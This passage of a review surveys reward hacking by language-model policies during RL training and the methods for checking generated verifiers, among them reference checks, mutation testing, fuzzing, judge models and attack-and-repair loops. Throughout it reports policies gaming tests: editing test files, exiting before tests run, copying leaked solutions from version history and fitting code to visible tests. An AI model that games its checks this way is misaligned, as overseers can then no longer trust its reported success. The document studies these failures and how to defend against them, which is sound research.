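Training length matters in some settings. If Helff and colleagues had stopped after 200 steps, they would have seen no exploitation. Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model that continued the same training for longer than its predecessor, took 13 shortcuts on the 1,000 puzzles, while its predecessor took none. But Zhang saw no growth in exploitation over 800 steps. More training gives a policy more chances to find and reinforce a trick, but this makes no difference if the tests contain no useful one.

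Longer tasks leave more room for partial or mistaken work to pass. This may be why lenient tests did measurable harm in *Arctic-SWE* but not on exercises of a few lines. Zhang cites research on long agent tasks in which a "verification gap" widened by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. But the published comparisons also differ in many other ways, so they can't isolate the effect of length.

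The best explanation is that exploitation grows when one trick works on many tasks. Listing the trains solves every puzzle, whereas each gap in the MBPP tests lets through a mistake on only one exercise. Li and colleagues propose this explanation, contrasting Zhang's results with an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues. In that experiment, a small amount of contaminated training data taught a model to edit the test file, which works on any task, and reinforcement learning then made the trick more common. Li and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because nobody has measured on a real test suite how widely a language model's mistakes are shared. Zhang's results also fit it only loosely. If the other tasks had been discouraging each mistake, the share of rewarded errors should have fallen, but it stayed level in two of the three models.

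If the explanation is right, Zhang's reassuring result may not apply to generated verifiers. The people who wrote the MBPP tests left different gaps in different exercises. A single model that writes 100,000 suites may leave out the same kind of case in most of them, and a policy would then be rewarded for the same mistake on a large share of the tasks. None of these experiments compares a policy trained on suites that share a gap to one trained on suites with the same number of gaps scattered across different kinds of cases.

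### Whether learned cheating spreads

A flawed verifier might also change how a model behaves outside its training tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to hack its rewards went on to misbehave more widely.

Rewarding wrong code may not lead to wider misbehaviour if the code wasn't an attempt to cheat. A program that overwrites the tests, or quits before they run, is recognisably cheating, and rewarding it may strengthen a general tendency to cheat that also affects other situations. A program that starts its maximum at 0 is wrong, but otherwise reads like any other attempt at the task. Zhang points out that natural false positives of this kind lack the element of cheating on which the Anthropic result seems to depend, but didn't test the trained models for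 wider misbehaviour.

Some outputs are hard to classify as either honest mistakes or tampering. GPT-5's answer to the train puzzle was a list written in the form of a rule, and it required no tampering with the checker. In the audits of command-line tasks, most exploits were programs that passed the tests without doing any real work. Neither kind of output is an honest mistake, and natural gaps in a verifier are enough to reward both.

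A model may have learned to cheat even if it rarely hacks visibly. Zhang cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which the rate of visible hacking fell to 3% after the researchers switched to an accurate reward, although the model could still hack.

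## Checking generated verifiers without a human reader

A system that produces 35,000 candidate tasks a day needs automated checks. The most dependable checks run the verifier on outputs already known to be right or wrong. Others use a second model to read, attack or repair the verifier.

### Running a test on a correct solution

A reference check runs each generated test on the reference solution and discards the test if the solution fails. Rajan measured how many faulty tests this removes. In an attempt to repair 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks, a language model wrote new tests to catch wrong patches that the old tests had accepted. A judge model then read each new test and judged three times whether it would catch the wrong patch, and the majority verdict stood.

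According to the judge, the new tests repaired 10 of the 11 tasks. Rajan then ran the tests from eight of the judge's 24 approvals in the projects' own containers. Only one test worked as intended. Six failed on the correct patch, and the eighth could not run in its test file.

Rajan repeated the repair with a reference check placed before the judge. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the correct patch, a defect rate of 61.9%.

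One of the six faulty tests in the earlier sample had the expected behaviour backwards. It tested `escape`, a function in the web framework Django that makes text safe to display by replacing special characters with codes, such as `<` with `&lt;`. The generated test required `escape` to turn codes back into characters. If the test passed in `&lt;` and expected `<`, for example, the correct function would fail, because it also replaces the ampersand and returns `&amp;lt;`.

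The wrong patch would probably fail this test, so the judge may have been right that the test would catch it. But every correct repair would fail it too, so if the test had entered the suite, no attempt at the task could have earned a reward without breaking the function.

Discarding faulty tests leaves many tasks without a repair. Rajan estimates that with the reference check alone, only 3 of the 11 tasks would have counted as repaired. Letting the model try for up to three rounds raised this to 9. Simply asking for more tests worked as well as asking for different kinds of tests. The whole run cost $3.60 in model calls.

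The figure of 9 out of 11 still depends partly on the judge, because the procedure ran each new test on the correct patch but not on the wrong patch it was supposed to catch. Rajan already had the wrong patches, so running the tests on them would have shown whether each test caught its patch, without relying on the judge.

A pipeline without a reference solution can't make even this check. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write verifiers for 222 agent tasks, using only each task's instruction and environment. They ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden solutions with known labels. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid ones.

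For the nine models with detailed records, 88% to 96% of the wrongful rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task, right or wrong. Running such a verifier on one correct solution would have revealed the problem.

The reference check can't detect a test that also accepts wrong solutions. It also shows little when the expected output comes from running the reference solution, because that solution then passes automatically, even on an illegal input. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report on agents that operate graphical interfaces, adds a second stage to the fail-before, pass-after condition, which checks whether the verifier captures the instruction or only agrees with the reference.

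### Testing the tests with wrong programs

Finding lax tests requires wrong solutions to run them on. Old submissions can supply these for contest problems, but for other tasks a pipeline has to produce them itself. The traditional method is mutation testing, which introduces small faults into a correct program and counts how many the tests catch.

A language model can write faulty programs that a test suite fails to catch. Kiele (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, gave a model the problem, a correct solution and the existing tests, and asked for a faulty program that passes them. On HumanEval, 87.7% of the resulting programs passed the existing tests but failed a separate trusted check, as did 79.1% on MBPP. Each of these programs has a fault that the existing tests miss and a new test could catch.

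Faulty programs can also help a pipeline choose which tests to keep. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RobustTests, in which a model first writes many faulty programs for a contest problem. The system keeps those that pass some of the existing tests but not all, and drops any that fail exactly the same tests as another. It then gives the model batches of the remaining programs, and the model writes tests that at least one program in the batch should fail. The system groups these tests by which faulty programs they reject and picks tests from each group.

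The table applies this to programs that should return the largest number in a list.

| Test | Starts its maximum at 0 | Ignores the last number | Returns the first number |
|---|---|---|---|
| [10, 5] | passes | passes | passes |
| [1, 2, 9] | passes | fails | fails |
| [4, 8] | passes | fails | fails |
| [−2, −4] | fails | passes | passes |

The first test rejects no programs, so it adds nothing here. The second and third reject the same programs, so one of them is enough. Only the last test catches the program that starts at 0. None of the four would catch a program that crashes on an empty list, because no program in the table makes that mistake.

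RobustTests also misses wrong programs that pass every existing test. It can't distinguish them from correct ones, so they never enter its pool of faulty programs, yet these are the programs that earn undeserved reward. Kiele's method looks for such programs directly, but needs a trusted check to confirm that they are wrong.

RobustTests also found that using a reference solution does not guarantee valid tests. It computed every expected output from a reference solution and used a generated input validator, which discarded about 30% of the raw tests. When people inspected the accepted tests, about 10% were still invalid. At that rate, a suite of 40 tests would contain about four invalid ones, any of which might reject a correct program. RobustTests partly compensates by giving programs that pass only some tests up to a tenth of a point.

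Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, train a model to write tests by rewarding it for each test that catches a fault its earlier tests missed. Compared with previous methods, its test suites had 19.3% fewer tests and a 28.5% higher mutation score, which measures how many planted faults they catch.

A set of wrong solutions needs checking as well, because it may not cover every condition that a verifier should enforce. Yin and colleagues checked theirs by removing or weakening one condition at a time in the trusted verifiers and confirming that at least one stored solution then got a different verdict. All the changes passed this check, across 1,410 combinations of task and type of change. They also dropped 45 of the original 267 tasks during screening because the benchmarks' own verifiers had faults. For 35 of these, the script that read the test results counted skipped tests as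 passes.

### Fuzzing a verifier before training

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to find ones it handles badly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers. The method takes tasks with known answers, alters outputs in ways that make most of them wrong, and runs each output through both an ordinary verifier and a stricter one. Outputs that only the ordinary verifier accepts may be false positives.

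One of Ray's verifiers checks tool calls, the structured messages a model sends to ask a program to do something, such as schedule a meeting. The table shows how many of 500 wrong calls the verifier accepted as Ray added checks.

| Check added | Wrong calls accepted |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| The tool name is correct | 374 |
| The values are correct | 187 |
| There are no extra fields | 124 |
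| No field appears twice | 62 |
| The output contains nothing but the call | 0 |

Checking the values removed the most errors. The final zero means only that the strictest version caught every wrong call in this set. Ray planted the bugs and designed both the wrong outputs and the strict verifier, so the experiment can't show how common such bugs are in practice.

A test of existing software better shows what fuzzing can find. The open-source checker math-verify accepted all 40 correct answers and 10 of the 60 that Ray had labelled wrong. Those ten outputs contained the right number but didn't present it as the final answer in the required way. A stricter checker also accepted all 40 correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. However, it could interpret only 76 of the 100 outputs, compared with 90 for math-verify, so it might reject correct answers in formats that Ray didn't include.

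A third tool rejected all 80 wrong tool calls because it couldn't parse any of them. A low false positive rate means little without a test on correct outputs, since a verifier can achieve it by rejecting everything, as some in *VerifierBench* do.

Generated outputs may also differ from what a policy will write. Sampling from the policy itself avoids this. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhang's experiment on MBPP, an audit of 16 programs per problem predicted which test suites would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of those false positives.

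### A judge that reads the task

Running a verifier on known right and wrong solutions can still miss requirements that appear only in the tests and not in the instruction.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team uses a judge model to look for mismatches between instructions and tests in software tasks. The judge is an agent inside the task's container that reads the instruction, repository and tests, and can run commands. It then decides whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests match it.

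The team compared these verdicts with human labels. The table shows results for a Qwen-Max judge that takes the majority of three votes.

| What the judge receives | Clear instruction: precision / recall | Tests match: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 95.50% / 92.21% | 73.47% / 76.60% |
| The task and labelled examples | 100% / 85.71% | 78.72% / 78.72% |
| The task, examples and the correct patch | 100% / 83.12% | 75.93% / 87.23% |

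The judge recognises clear instructions much more reliably than it recognises tests that match the instruction. If precision here means the share of approved tasks that people also approved, about a quarter of the tasks that pass the filter still have tests that don't match the instruction. The sample also seems small. The last result is consistent with 41 correct approvals out of 54, which would give a 95% interval of roughly 63% to 85%.

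Showing the judge the correct patch had a mixed effect. The percentages are consistent with four more correct approvals and three more wrong ones. A judge that has seen the patch may better understand what the tests check, but it may also accept a requirement that appears only in the patch.

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* reports a similar problem in web environments, where a single review by a language model left many defects that made tasks impossible. Fixed rules caught simple structural errors but missed broken sequences of steps, and they sometimes made tasks harder for people to complete.

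### Attack, repair and confirm

A judge can overlook a gap in a verifier that an agent would find by trying to exploit it. Zhong and colleagues therefore use three agents. A hacker tries to earn the reward without doing the task, a fixer changes the verifier to block the successful attack, and a solver attempts the task honestly. If the solver fails, the system undoes the change. Otherwise, the hacker attacks the new version. The process repeats until the hacker's attacks stop succeeding or the system reaches its round limit.

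The hacker can read the verifier's code, which a policy in training normally can't. This helps a weaker model find gaps that a stronger one might discover without the code. Fixers working on different tasks share repairs to common scripts.

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the results with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the share of successful attacks fell from 39% to 17%. When the attacker received descriptions of publicly known weaknesses, it fell only from 50% to 39%. On KernelBench, where a model must write fast programs for graphics processors, the success rates for both kinds of attack fell to zero, from 76% and 62%. Those tasks share one verifier, so the result covers only one script.

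Zeng and colleagues first move the verifier to a separate container and copy over only the files it needs, so that an agent can't alter the verifier directly. They then run a loop of attack and repair with two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows the results, as shares of attempts, when the stronger Claude Opus 5 attempted the tasks.

| Tasks | Stage | Honest attempts accepted | Attacks succeeding without the verifier's code | Attacks succeeding with the code |
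|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, 102 tasks | Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| | Separate container | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| | After the loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| SETA, 155 generated tasks | Original | 95.3% | 90.1% | 98.9% |
| | Separate container | 96.3% | 62.8% | 95.1% |
| | After the loop | 90.3% | 35.1% | 74.2% |
| KernelBench, 53 tasks | Original | 98.7% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
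| | Separate container | 100% | 3.1% | 92.5% |
| | After the loop | 98.1% | 0% | 81.1% |

The separate container removed most of the easy attacks on KernelBench but far fewer on SETA, where many of the gaps are in what the tests check. About a third of the blind attacks on SETA still succeeded after hardening. The SETA tasks came from a set already known to be exploitable and the Terminal-Bench tasks did not, so this result doesn't show that generated tests are harder to repair.

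Repeated repair worked better than fixing everything at once. When the fixer received up to 15 attacks on each Terminal-Bench task and made a single repair, 24.5% of Opus 5's blind attacks still succeeded, compared with 12.1% after the full loop. A repair can introduce a new weakness, or leave one that shows up only after easier attacks stop working. Hiding the verifier's code from the hacker in the loop raised the success rate of blind attacks after the full loop to 25.8%.

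Some tasks can't be fixed by editing the verifier. Zhong and colleagues, for example, describe one that requires securely deleting a file. From inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

The Qwen team argues that no fixed verifier stays effective as the policy improves, so developers must keep updating their verifiers. The high success rates of attackers with access to the code support this view, because they show that gaps remain for a more capable policy to find. But neither hardening project trained a policy on its repaired verifiers, so we don't know how many of these gaps a policy would find during training.

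### When the checker is also a model

Using a model to check a verifier written by a model leads to a regress, because the second model's work also needs checking. Running code can end the regress, but only for the part of the question that the code settles.

| Check | What running code establishes | What may still depend on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference check | The test accepts one particular solution | Whether that solution is correct |
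| Wrong programs | The suite rejects these programs | Which mistakes the programs contain |
| Fuzzing | How the verifier treats these outputs | Whether their labels are right |
| Task-quality judge | The results of any commands it runs | The verdict itself |
| Attack and repair | Whether an attempt earns the reward | Whether the attempt did the task |

The reference check was strong evidence in Rajan's experiment because the projects' developers had written and accepted the correct patches. It is much weaker when one model writes both the solution and the tests. Unlike another model's approval, contest verdicts and human labels are also outside evidence.

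Yin and colleagues found that models often fail to catch their own mistakes by testing. In one task, an agent had to handle a customer's credit-card request. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier whose list of permitted tools left out a harmless query that the instructions allowed. The model's own test solution didn't use that query, so the test didn't reveal the omission. The finished verifier rejected all nine valid solutions.

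The researchers examined 16 verifiers with unjustified requirements of this kind. The model had tested eight of them only on solutions that met the mistaken requirement, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped. It submitted the other eight even though no test solution had passed them. The researchers chose these cases to explain known failures, so the even split is not evidence of how common each problem is. Setting GPT-6 Astra to reason for longer barely changed its overall score.

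A different model might notice the missing query, but models tend to make the same mistakes. Zhong and colleagues see this as an advantage when looking for attacks, because a hacker that resembles the policy is likely to find the same tricks the policy would find in training. The argument is weaker for honest mistakes. If the hacker, fixer and solver all overlook a requirement, none of them will notice that the tests omit it, and the policy will probably overlook it too.

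The loops also use a judge to decide whether a successful attempt was an attack or honest work. Zhong and colleagues inspected the first 49 environments that a judge had marked as hacked and found none marked by mistake. This doesn't show how many attacks the judge had marked as honest work.

Mistaking a cheating solution for an honest one could make a gap in the tests permanent. Zeng and colleagues store honest solutions and require every later version of the verifier to accept them. They screen the initial collection for cheating, but describe later additions only as solutions that pass and can be run again. If one of these passed because of a gap in the tests, the system would reject any repair that closed the gap.

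### Correct solutions that a stricter verifier rejects

Hardening a verifier can also make it reject correct work. In Zhong and colleagues' Terminal-Bench experiment, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2% after hardening. One repaired verifier compared a program's intermediate calculations with a reference. The comparison stopped attackers from faking success, but it also caused the verifier to reject solutions that used a legitimate variation of the method.

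Validation reduces the share of honest attempts that generated verifiers reject. Zeng and colleagues replay stored solutions, have one model review each change, and have another model attempt the task from scratch. On Terminal-Bench, verifiers accepted 91.2% of Opus 5's honest attempts with these three safeguards and 71.2% without them. The unvalidated verifiers stopped more attacks by agents that could read the code, but only by about six percentage points. Replay seems to matter most, since removing it alone lowered honest acceptance to 87.6%, while removing either of the others alone did not lower it.

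Even with validation, the effect on honest attempts varied. On the generated SETA tasks, acceptance of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. Zeng and colleagues had excluded tasks that a weaker model couldn't solve once the verifier was in its own container, so the drop across all tasks may be larger. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi cite a project that cut exploits of graders for tool-using agents from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success.

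These falls in acceptance include correct rejections as well as false negatives. An honest attempt can be wrong and still pass a lax test, and a better verifier should reject it. The experiments count the honest attempts that earn the reward but don't establish which are correct.

Hardening a verifier can be worthwhile even if it then rejects more correct work. If hardening lowers the acceptance rate from 20% to 5% for wrong outputs and from 95% to 85% for correct ones, precision rises from about 35% to 65% for a policy that is right 10% of the time.

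The trade-off is much worse if the rejected solutions all use the same method. In the KernelBench experiment, Zhong and colleagues checked repairs only against a reference solution, which didn't use the standard function for loading custom graphics code. The final verifier blocked that function and rejected every honest solution, although the reference still passed. A further repair restored acceptance of honest solutions to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro without letting any of the tested attacks through. If the faulty version had been used in training, it would have penalised the method that the task's instructions demonstrate.

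## Many environments or thorough checks

Judge models, attack-and-repair loops and replays of stored solutions all cost money and discard some sound work. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to decide how to split it between generating tasks and checking them.

People can't read every task at the current scale. At half an hour per task, one person working full time would need about 90 years to read Prime Intellect's collection of about 365,000 tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pool of nearly one million tasks for training a single model, Beam. Reading those at the same rate would take about 250 years.

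### What $1,000 buys

Suppose a developer has $1,000, and a task costs $0.23 to generate and $0.12 to check. A quarter of the generated tasks are flawed. The check catches 80% of the flawed tasks but also discards 10% of the sound ones.

Without checks, the money buys about 3,260 sound tasks and 1,090 flawed ones. With checks, each candidate costs $0.35, so the developer can afford only about 2,860 candidates. About 1,930 sound tasks and 140 flawed ones remain after checking. Checking cuts the flawed share from 25% to 7%, but it also leaves the developer with about 1,330 fewer sound tasks.

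Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a flawed task does. If each one cancels the benefit of h sound tasks, the two options are equally good when

$$3{,}261 - 1{,}087h = 1{,}929 - 143h$$

which gives h ≈ 1.4. The table repeats the calculation for generators that make fewer or more mistakes.

| Share of generated tasks that are flawed | Unchecked: sound / flawed | Checked: sound / flawed | Checking is better if h is above |
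|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,130 / 217 | 2,443 / 29 | 8.9 |
| 25% | 3,261 / 1,087 | 1,929 / 143 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2,174 / 2,174 | 1,286 / 286 | 0.5 |

If a generator rarely produces flawed tasks, checking is worthwhile only when a flawed task does a lot of harm. The threshold is lower if the generator often produces them, and checking is then worthwhile even when a flawed task does only half as much harm as a sound task does good.

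The two prices come from different kinds of task, so the example shows only the form of the trade-off. He et al. paid $0.23 per contest problem for GPT-4o to write the tests. The $0.12 comes from Rajan's search for incorrect patches that pass the tests, which cost $6.04 in model calls for 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, not counting computing time. A similar search on R2E-Gym cost about $0.41 per task. The example's one-quarter figure is close to the share of tasks that Rajan found hackable, but the 80% and 10% are assumptions.

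### Adding the cost of training

The example also leaves out the cost of training on each task, which can be far larger than either price. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that reinforcement learning uses around $2,400 of compute per task.

Let c be the training cost per task. In the example, 72.5% of the candidates pass the check, and 67.5% pass it and are sound. The cost per sound task is then

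$$\text{unchecked: } \frac{0.23 + c}{0.75} \qquad \text{checked: } \frac{0.35 + 0.725\,c}{0.675}$$

Checking lowers the cost per sound task when c is above about $0.82, even if the only harm from flawed tasks is wasted compute. At $2,400 per task, a budget of $10 million pays for training on about 4,170 tasks with or without checks. About 3,880 of those tasks are sound with checks, compared with about 3,120 without.

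At that training cost, the check would still pay for itself at $420 per candidate, which could buy several hours of an expert's time. So human review can be affordable for the tasks that use the most compute, although finding enough reviewers may still be hard. A small model writing short programs uses far less compute per task, so the original prices matter more there.

### The case for volume

Supporters of volume argue first that people can design only so many environments by hand, and that a model trained on a few of them may learn skills that don't carry over to others. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model writes both the program that generates problems and the verifier. The pipeline produced over ten times as many reasoning environments as earlier projects. Training on them raised scores on two sets of difficult reasoning questions, BBH and BBEH, by 14% and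 27%. Those are relative gains, so a 27% rise from a low starting score may be only a few points. The pipeline also has a judge model evaluate each environment, so the result doesn't show that developers can skip checking.

Supporters can also cite Plesner and colleagues, who reversed test results at random and found little loss at rates of up to 15%. If flaws in generated tasks behaved like those random reversals, a developer would gain little by removing them. An impossible task does even less damage, since it mostly wastes compute.

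Bad tasks are also cheap to replace. In *EnvScaler* (2026), a new environment costs about $1 and each further scenario in it about $0.06. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports a total of $302 for 1,118 tasks in imitation apps, but only 82.65% of the environments passed the pipeline's own verification. The developers kept the last version of the others, close to 200 environments, in the training set so that their models would train on the same tasks as models trained in the real apps.

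Tasks also have a short useful life, which gives developers less reason to perfect them. One researcher whom Barber and Denain interviewed suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

### The case for checking

The argument that training tolerates noisy rewards is weakest for the errors that generated verifiers make, because lasting gaps in the tests don't average out the way randomly reversed verdicts do.

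Flawed and uninformative tasks also use up compute. *HybridResearcher* (2026) compared a curated set of tasks with the full pool of 21,000 tasks it came from. In the curated set, 71% of the groups of attempts had enough difference in reward to update the policy, compared with 38% in the full pool. Getting the same number of useful groups from the full pool would take almost twice as many attempts.

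The strongest reason to check is that many tasks share parts. *CrossEnv* (2026) describes 100 environments that yield 51,566 candidate tasks, or more than 500 per environment. A leak in one environment could reward the same trick in hundreds of tasks. Li and colleagues' analysis suggests that mistakes are most likely to spread under these conditions.

*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that in early training runs, the policy found copies of the solution that the builders had left in the environment. In software-repair tasks, it read the fix from the project's version history. In CodeWorld, another family of tasks, it copied the missing code from a folder of build files. The same behaviors appeared on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench.

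The repair shows why sharing also reduces the work of checking. The developers removed the revealing history, the build files and the spare copies, and restored the test files before scoring. They could apply these changes to every environment without reading the tasks one by one. Likewise, carefully inspecting *CrossEnv*'s 100 environments would take about one five-hundredth as much work per task as inspecting each task equally carefully.

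*CrossEnv* tested a sample of 100 finished tasks, and every reference solution ran and earned full reward. On the subsets used for further tests, leaving out a required step always prevented a full score, and harmless changes in query order did not prevent one. Because the sample had only 100 tasks, the true rate of faulty reference solutions could still be as high as about 3%. The tests also cover only the mistakes the developers thought of, so they wouldn't reveal a leak like those in *Maco-RL*.

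### What environment builders say

The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly favored quality over quantity. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling "the number one bottleneck that people see". Several named resistance to reward hacking as the most important property of an environment, and one said achieving it takes many rounds of revision. A researcher complained that most imitation websites are buggy and useless because their builders generate them carelessly with a model.

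Commissioned tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000, and rarely as much as $20,000. An imitation website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee put a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. At these prices, leaving out a check that costs a few dollars makes little sense. Paying contractors to write the tasks doesn't guarantee that they do so without language models, and one researcher asked how a buyer can be sure.

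These are the opinions of 18 people, many of whom sell environments and so have a commercial reason to stress quality. But the laboratory researchers who buy environments raised the same concerns.

### Training with and without a filter

*The Verification Horizon* reports one of the more direct comparisons. The Qwen team trained a version of its Qwen-Turbo model on software tasks once with the filter that removes unclear instructions and mismatched tests, and once without it. The model trained with the filter did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, which cover more programming languages and harder repairs, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. The team presents the gains as training curves, so their size is hard to state. It also found that filtering raises the share of good tasks and shrinks the dataset, but still leaves a large pool.

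The filter helped even though its judge often misses tests that don't match the instruction. But the filter also changed the mix of difficulty by removing many of the tasks that the model never solves, so part of the gain may come from making fewer attempts at those tasks.

In a separate experiment on long projects, the team used an agent to inspect finished code and choose training examples. These examples produced better models than the same amount of randomly chosen data. That result favours checking, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the agent.

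The clearest comparison of a small checked set with a large unchecked one comes from *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Its pipeline starts from working open-source code. An agent removes one function of the program, describes what that function did, and records the original program's behaviour as tests. The policy then has to rebuild the missing function.

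Each task goes through several checks:

- In six fresh containers, the tests must fail twice on the incomplete code and pass four times on the original.
- An agent searches the environment for leftover copies of the solution. The pipeline rejects the task if a reviewer confirms that a copy lets the policy skip the work.
- A coding agent attempts the task four times, and a reviewing agent looks for correct attempts that failed and wrong ones that passed.
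- A stronger model makes several attempts, and the task stays only if some succeed and some fail.

Ye and colleagues trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model on 1,000, 3,000 and 5,545 of the checked tasks. Each increase in the number of tasks brought higher scores on SWE-bench Pro, on DeepSWE (another benchmark of software repairs), and on a held-out set from the same pipeline. Training on about 8,000 tasks that had not been cleaned or filtered gave lower scores on all three than training on 3,000 checked ones.

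Adding tasks helped when the tasks were checked, but 5,000 extra tasks did not make up for missing checks. However, the last filter removes flawed tasks along with sound ones that are too easy or too hard, and Ye and colleagues say that uniform success or failure doesn't reveal its cause. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from better verifiers.

Several other comparisons have the same difficulty.

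| Source | Smaller, filtered set | Larger set | Result | What the filter removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 3,000 tasks | About 8,000 tasks | Filtered set better on three evaluations | Leaks, faulty tests, tasks with uniform results |
| *HybridResearcher* | Curated tasks | 21,000 tasks | 27.2% against 21.0% | Noisy or uninformative tasks |
| *LEGO-RL* (2026) | 2,699 tasks | A pool not screened for difficulty | Gain against no gain | Tasks solved in none or all of four trials |
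| *Meta-Task* (2026) | 3,221 trajectories | 5,004 trajectories | Filtered set 3.3 points better | Shortcuts and very short attempts |

*LEGO-RL* most clearly separates filtering for reliability from filtering for difficulty. Its developers started with 36,884 software tasks and removed those that they couldn't build or grade reliably, which left 21,681. They then kept only the tasks that a model had solved one to three times in four attempts. They credit this second step with keeping enough useful groups in each round of training. A developer can therefore waste most of a training run on tasks that are too easy or too hard, even if their verifiers are sound.

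*Meta-Task* trains a model to imitate successful attempts instead of using reinforcement learning. All 5,004 attempts had passed their tests, but a judge model rejected more than a third of them. In some of the rejected attempts, comments in the code or an overly complete file of expected outputs had given the agent a shortcut. Removing the rejected attempts improved the trained model.

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, training on raw web environments gave weak results because faults in the environments caused many attempts to fail. Repairing the environments improved learning without any change to the reward. Training on the repaired environments with a reward for partial progress worked best. The final test also used synthetic websites, so the result may not carry over to real ones.

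Rajan cites BugPilot, a 2025 project that generates complex software bugs. Its model, FrogBoss, solved 54.6% of SWE-bench Verified after training on a dataset 25% smaller than those used in earlier work. The bugs also differed in kind from those in earlier work, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using fewer tasks.

Rajan's other example is *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), which describes realistic office tasks with rubrics written by experts. Training on these tasks raised a model's score on unseen tasks by 11.39 percentage points. The developers credit the range of difficulty, the detailed rubrics and the resemblance to real work. But a gain from good environments doesn't show how much the model would have learned from a larger number of cheap ones, and a buyer needs that comparison.

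These results don't show how to divide a budget between generating tasks and checking them, because the comparisons don't hold total cost equal. The checks in *CodeMidas* involve many agent attempts per task, which probably cost far more than 12 cents. The results do suggest that flawed and uninformative tasks are common enough in a raw pool to outweigh thousands of extra tasks. When generation is cheap, it is also possible to build a large pool and discard most of it through strict checks. *LEGO-RL* kept 7% of its candidates, and *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes cutting 14,399 generated environments to about 3,500 with judge models and a difficulty filter.

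### Checking where the reward leaks

A developer doesn't have to check every task equally. Zhang's experiment on short Python exercises shows that false positives can be spread unevenly across problems. Each problem gets a leakiness score from an audit of 16 programs written by the untrained model. The score is the share of the programs passing the original tests that fail the stricter ones.

This score predicted where the policy would later earn undeserved reward. The rank correlation between the score and undeserved reward was 0.80, where 1 would mean that both ordered the problems identically. Controlling for problem difficulty barely changed the correlation, to 0.79. For the other two models, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.70. On the 77 training problems that the audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

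The worst 18 of the 250 suites accounted for about half of these false positives. At half an hour per suite, one person could review those 18 in nine hours, whereas reading all 250 would take 125. If the same proportion held for 365,000 tasks, reviewing the suites that cause half of the false positives would take six or seven years of work instead of 90. That assumption is generous, because faults may be spread more evenly among longer tasks. Some of the 18 suites also rank among the worst because the stricter tests are wrong, so the reviewer would have to inspect both the suites and the stricter tests.

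The audit is least reliable on hard problems. For each of the three models, Zhang found one problem that looked clean beforehand, but more than half of the rewarded programs for it failed the stricter tests. The untrained models had passed the original tests on these problems only one to four times in 16 attempts, so there were few passing programs to audit. Auditing outputs from the training run filled some of the gaps, flagging 74 problems that the first audit had called clean. A developer doesn't need to generate these outputs separately, because training already produces them.

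The audit needs a second, stricter check. In this experiment, Zhang had one for every problem and could have used it as the reward. The audit is more useful when the stricter check is too slow or expensive to run on every output, as with a panel of strong judge models, an attacking agent or a person. The developer can then apply it to a few samples per task and spend the rest of the budget on the tasks that do badly.

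Rajan combines several signals into one score for deciding which tasks to keep:

$$\text{score} = 0.35\,V + 0.30\,(1 - H) + 0.20\,F_1 + 0.15\,D$$

V measures how well the verifier separates good patches from bad ones, and H is the share of attacks that succeed. F₁ measures how well a judge model's verdicts agree with the test results, and D uses other models' pass rates to estimate how much a policy could learn from the task. Tasks that score above 0.70 are kept, those between 0.40 and 0.70 are sent for repair, and the rest are dropped.

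Of the 50 tasks Rajan scored, 38 scored high enough to keep, 11 needed repair and one was dropped. But 14 were hackable, so at least two hackable tasks were among those kept. If a third of the attacks on a task succeed, the second term falls by only 0.10, and high marks on other parts of the score can offset that. Rajan chose the weights by judgment and notes that a developer who worries more about hacking could change them. A simpler remedy is to send every task with a confirmed exploit to repair, whatever its score.

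### Checking again as the policy improves

An audit before training finds the mistakes the untrained model makes. The model may make others as it improves, so several developers check again during training.

The Qwen team's software environments hid later versions of each project, but the policy still looked for solutions. In *The Verification Horizon*, the team reports that 4.3% of attempts during training retrieved part of a solution. These attempts passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. Other suspicious behaviour was more common but less rewarding. For example, 30% of attempts tailored the code to visible tests, and 51.6% of those passed.

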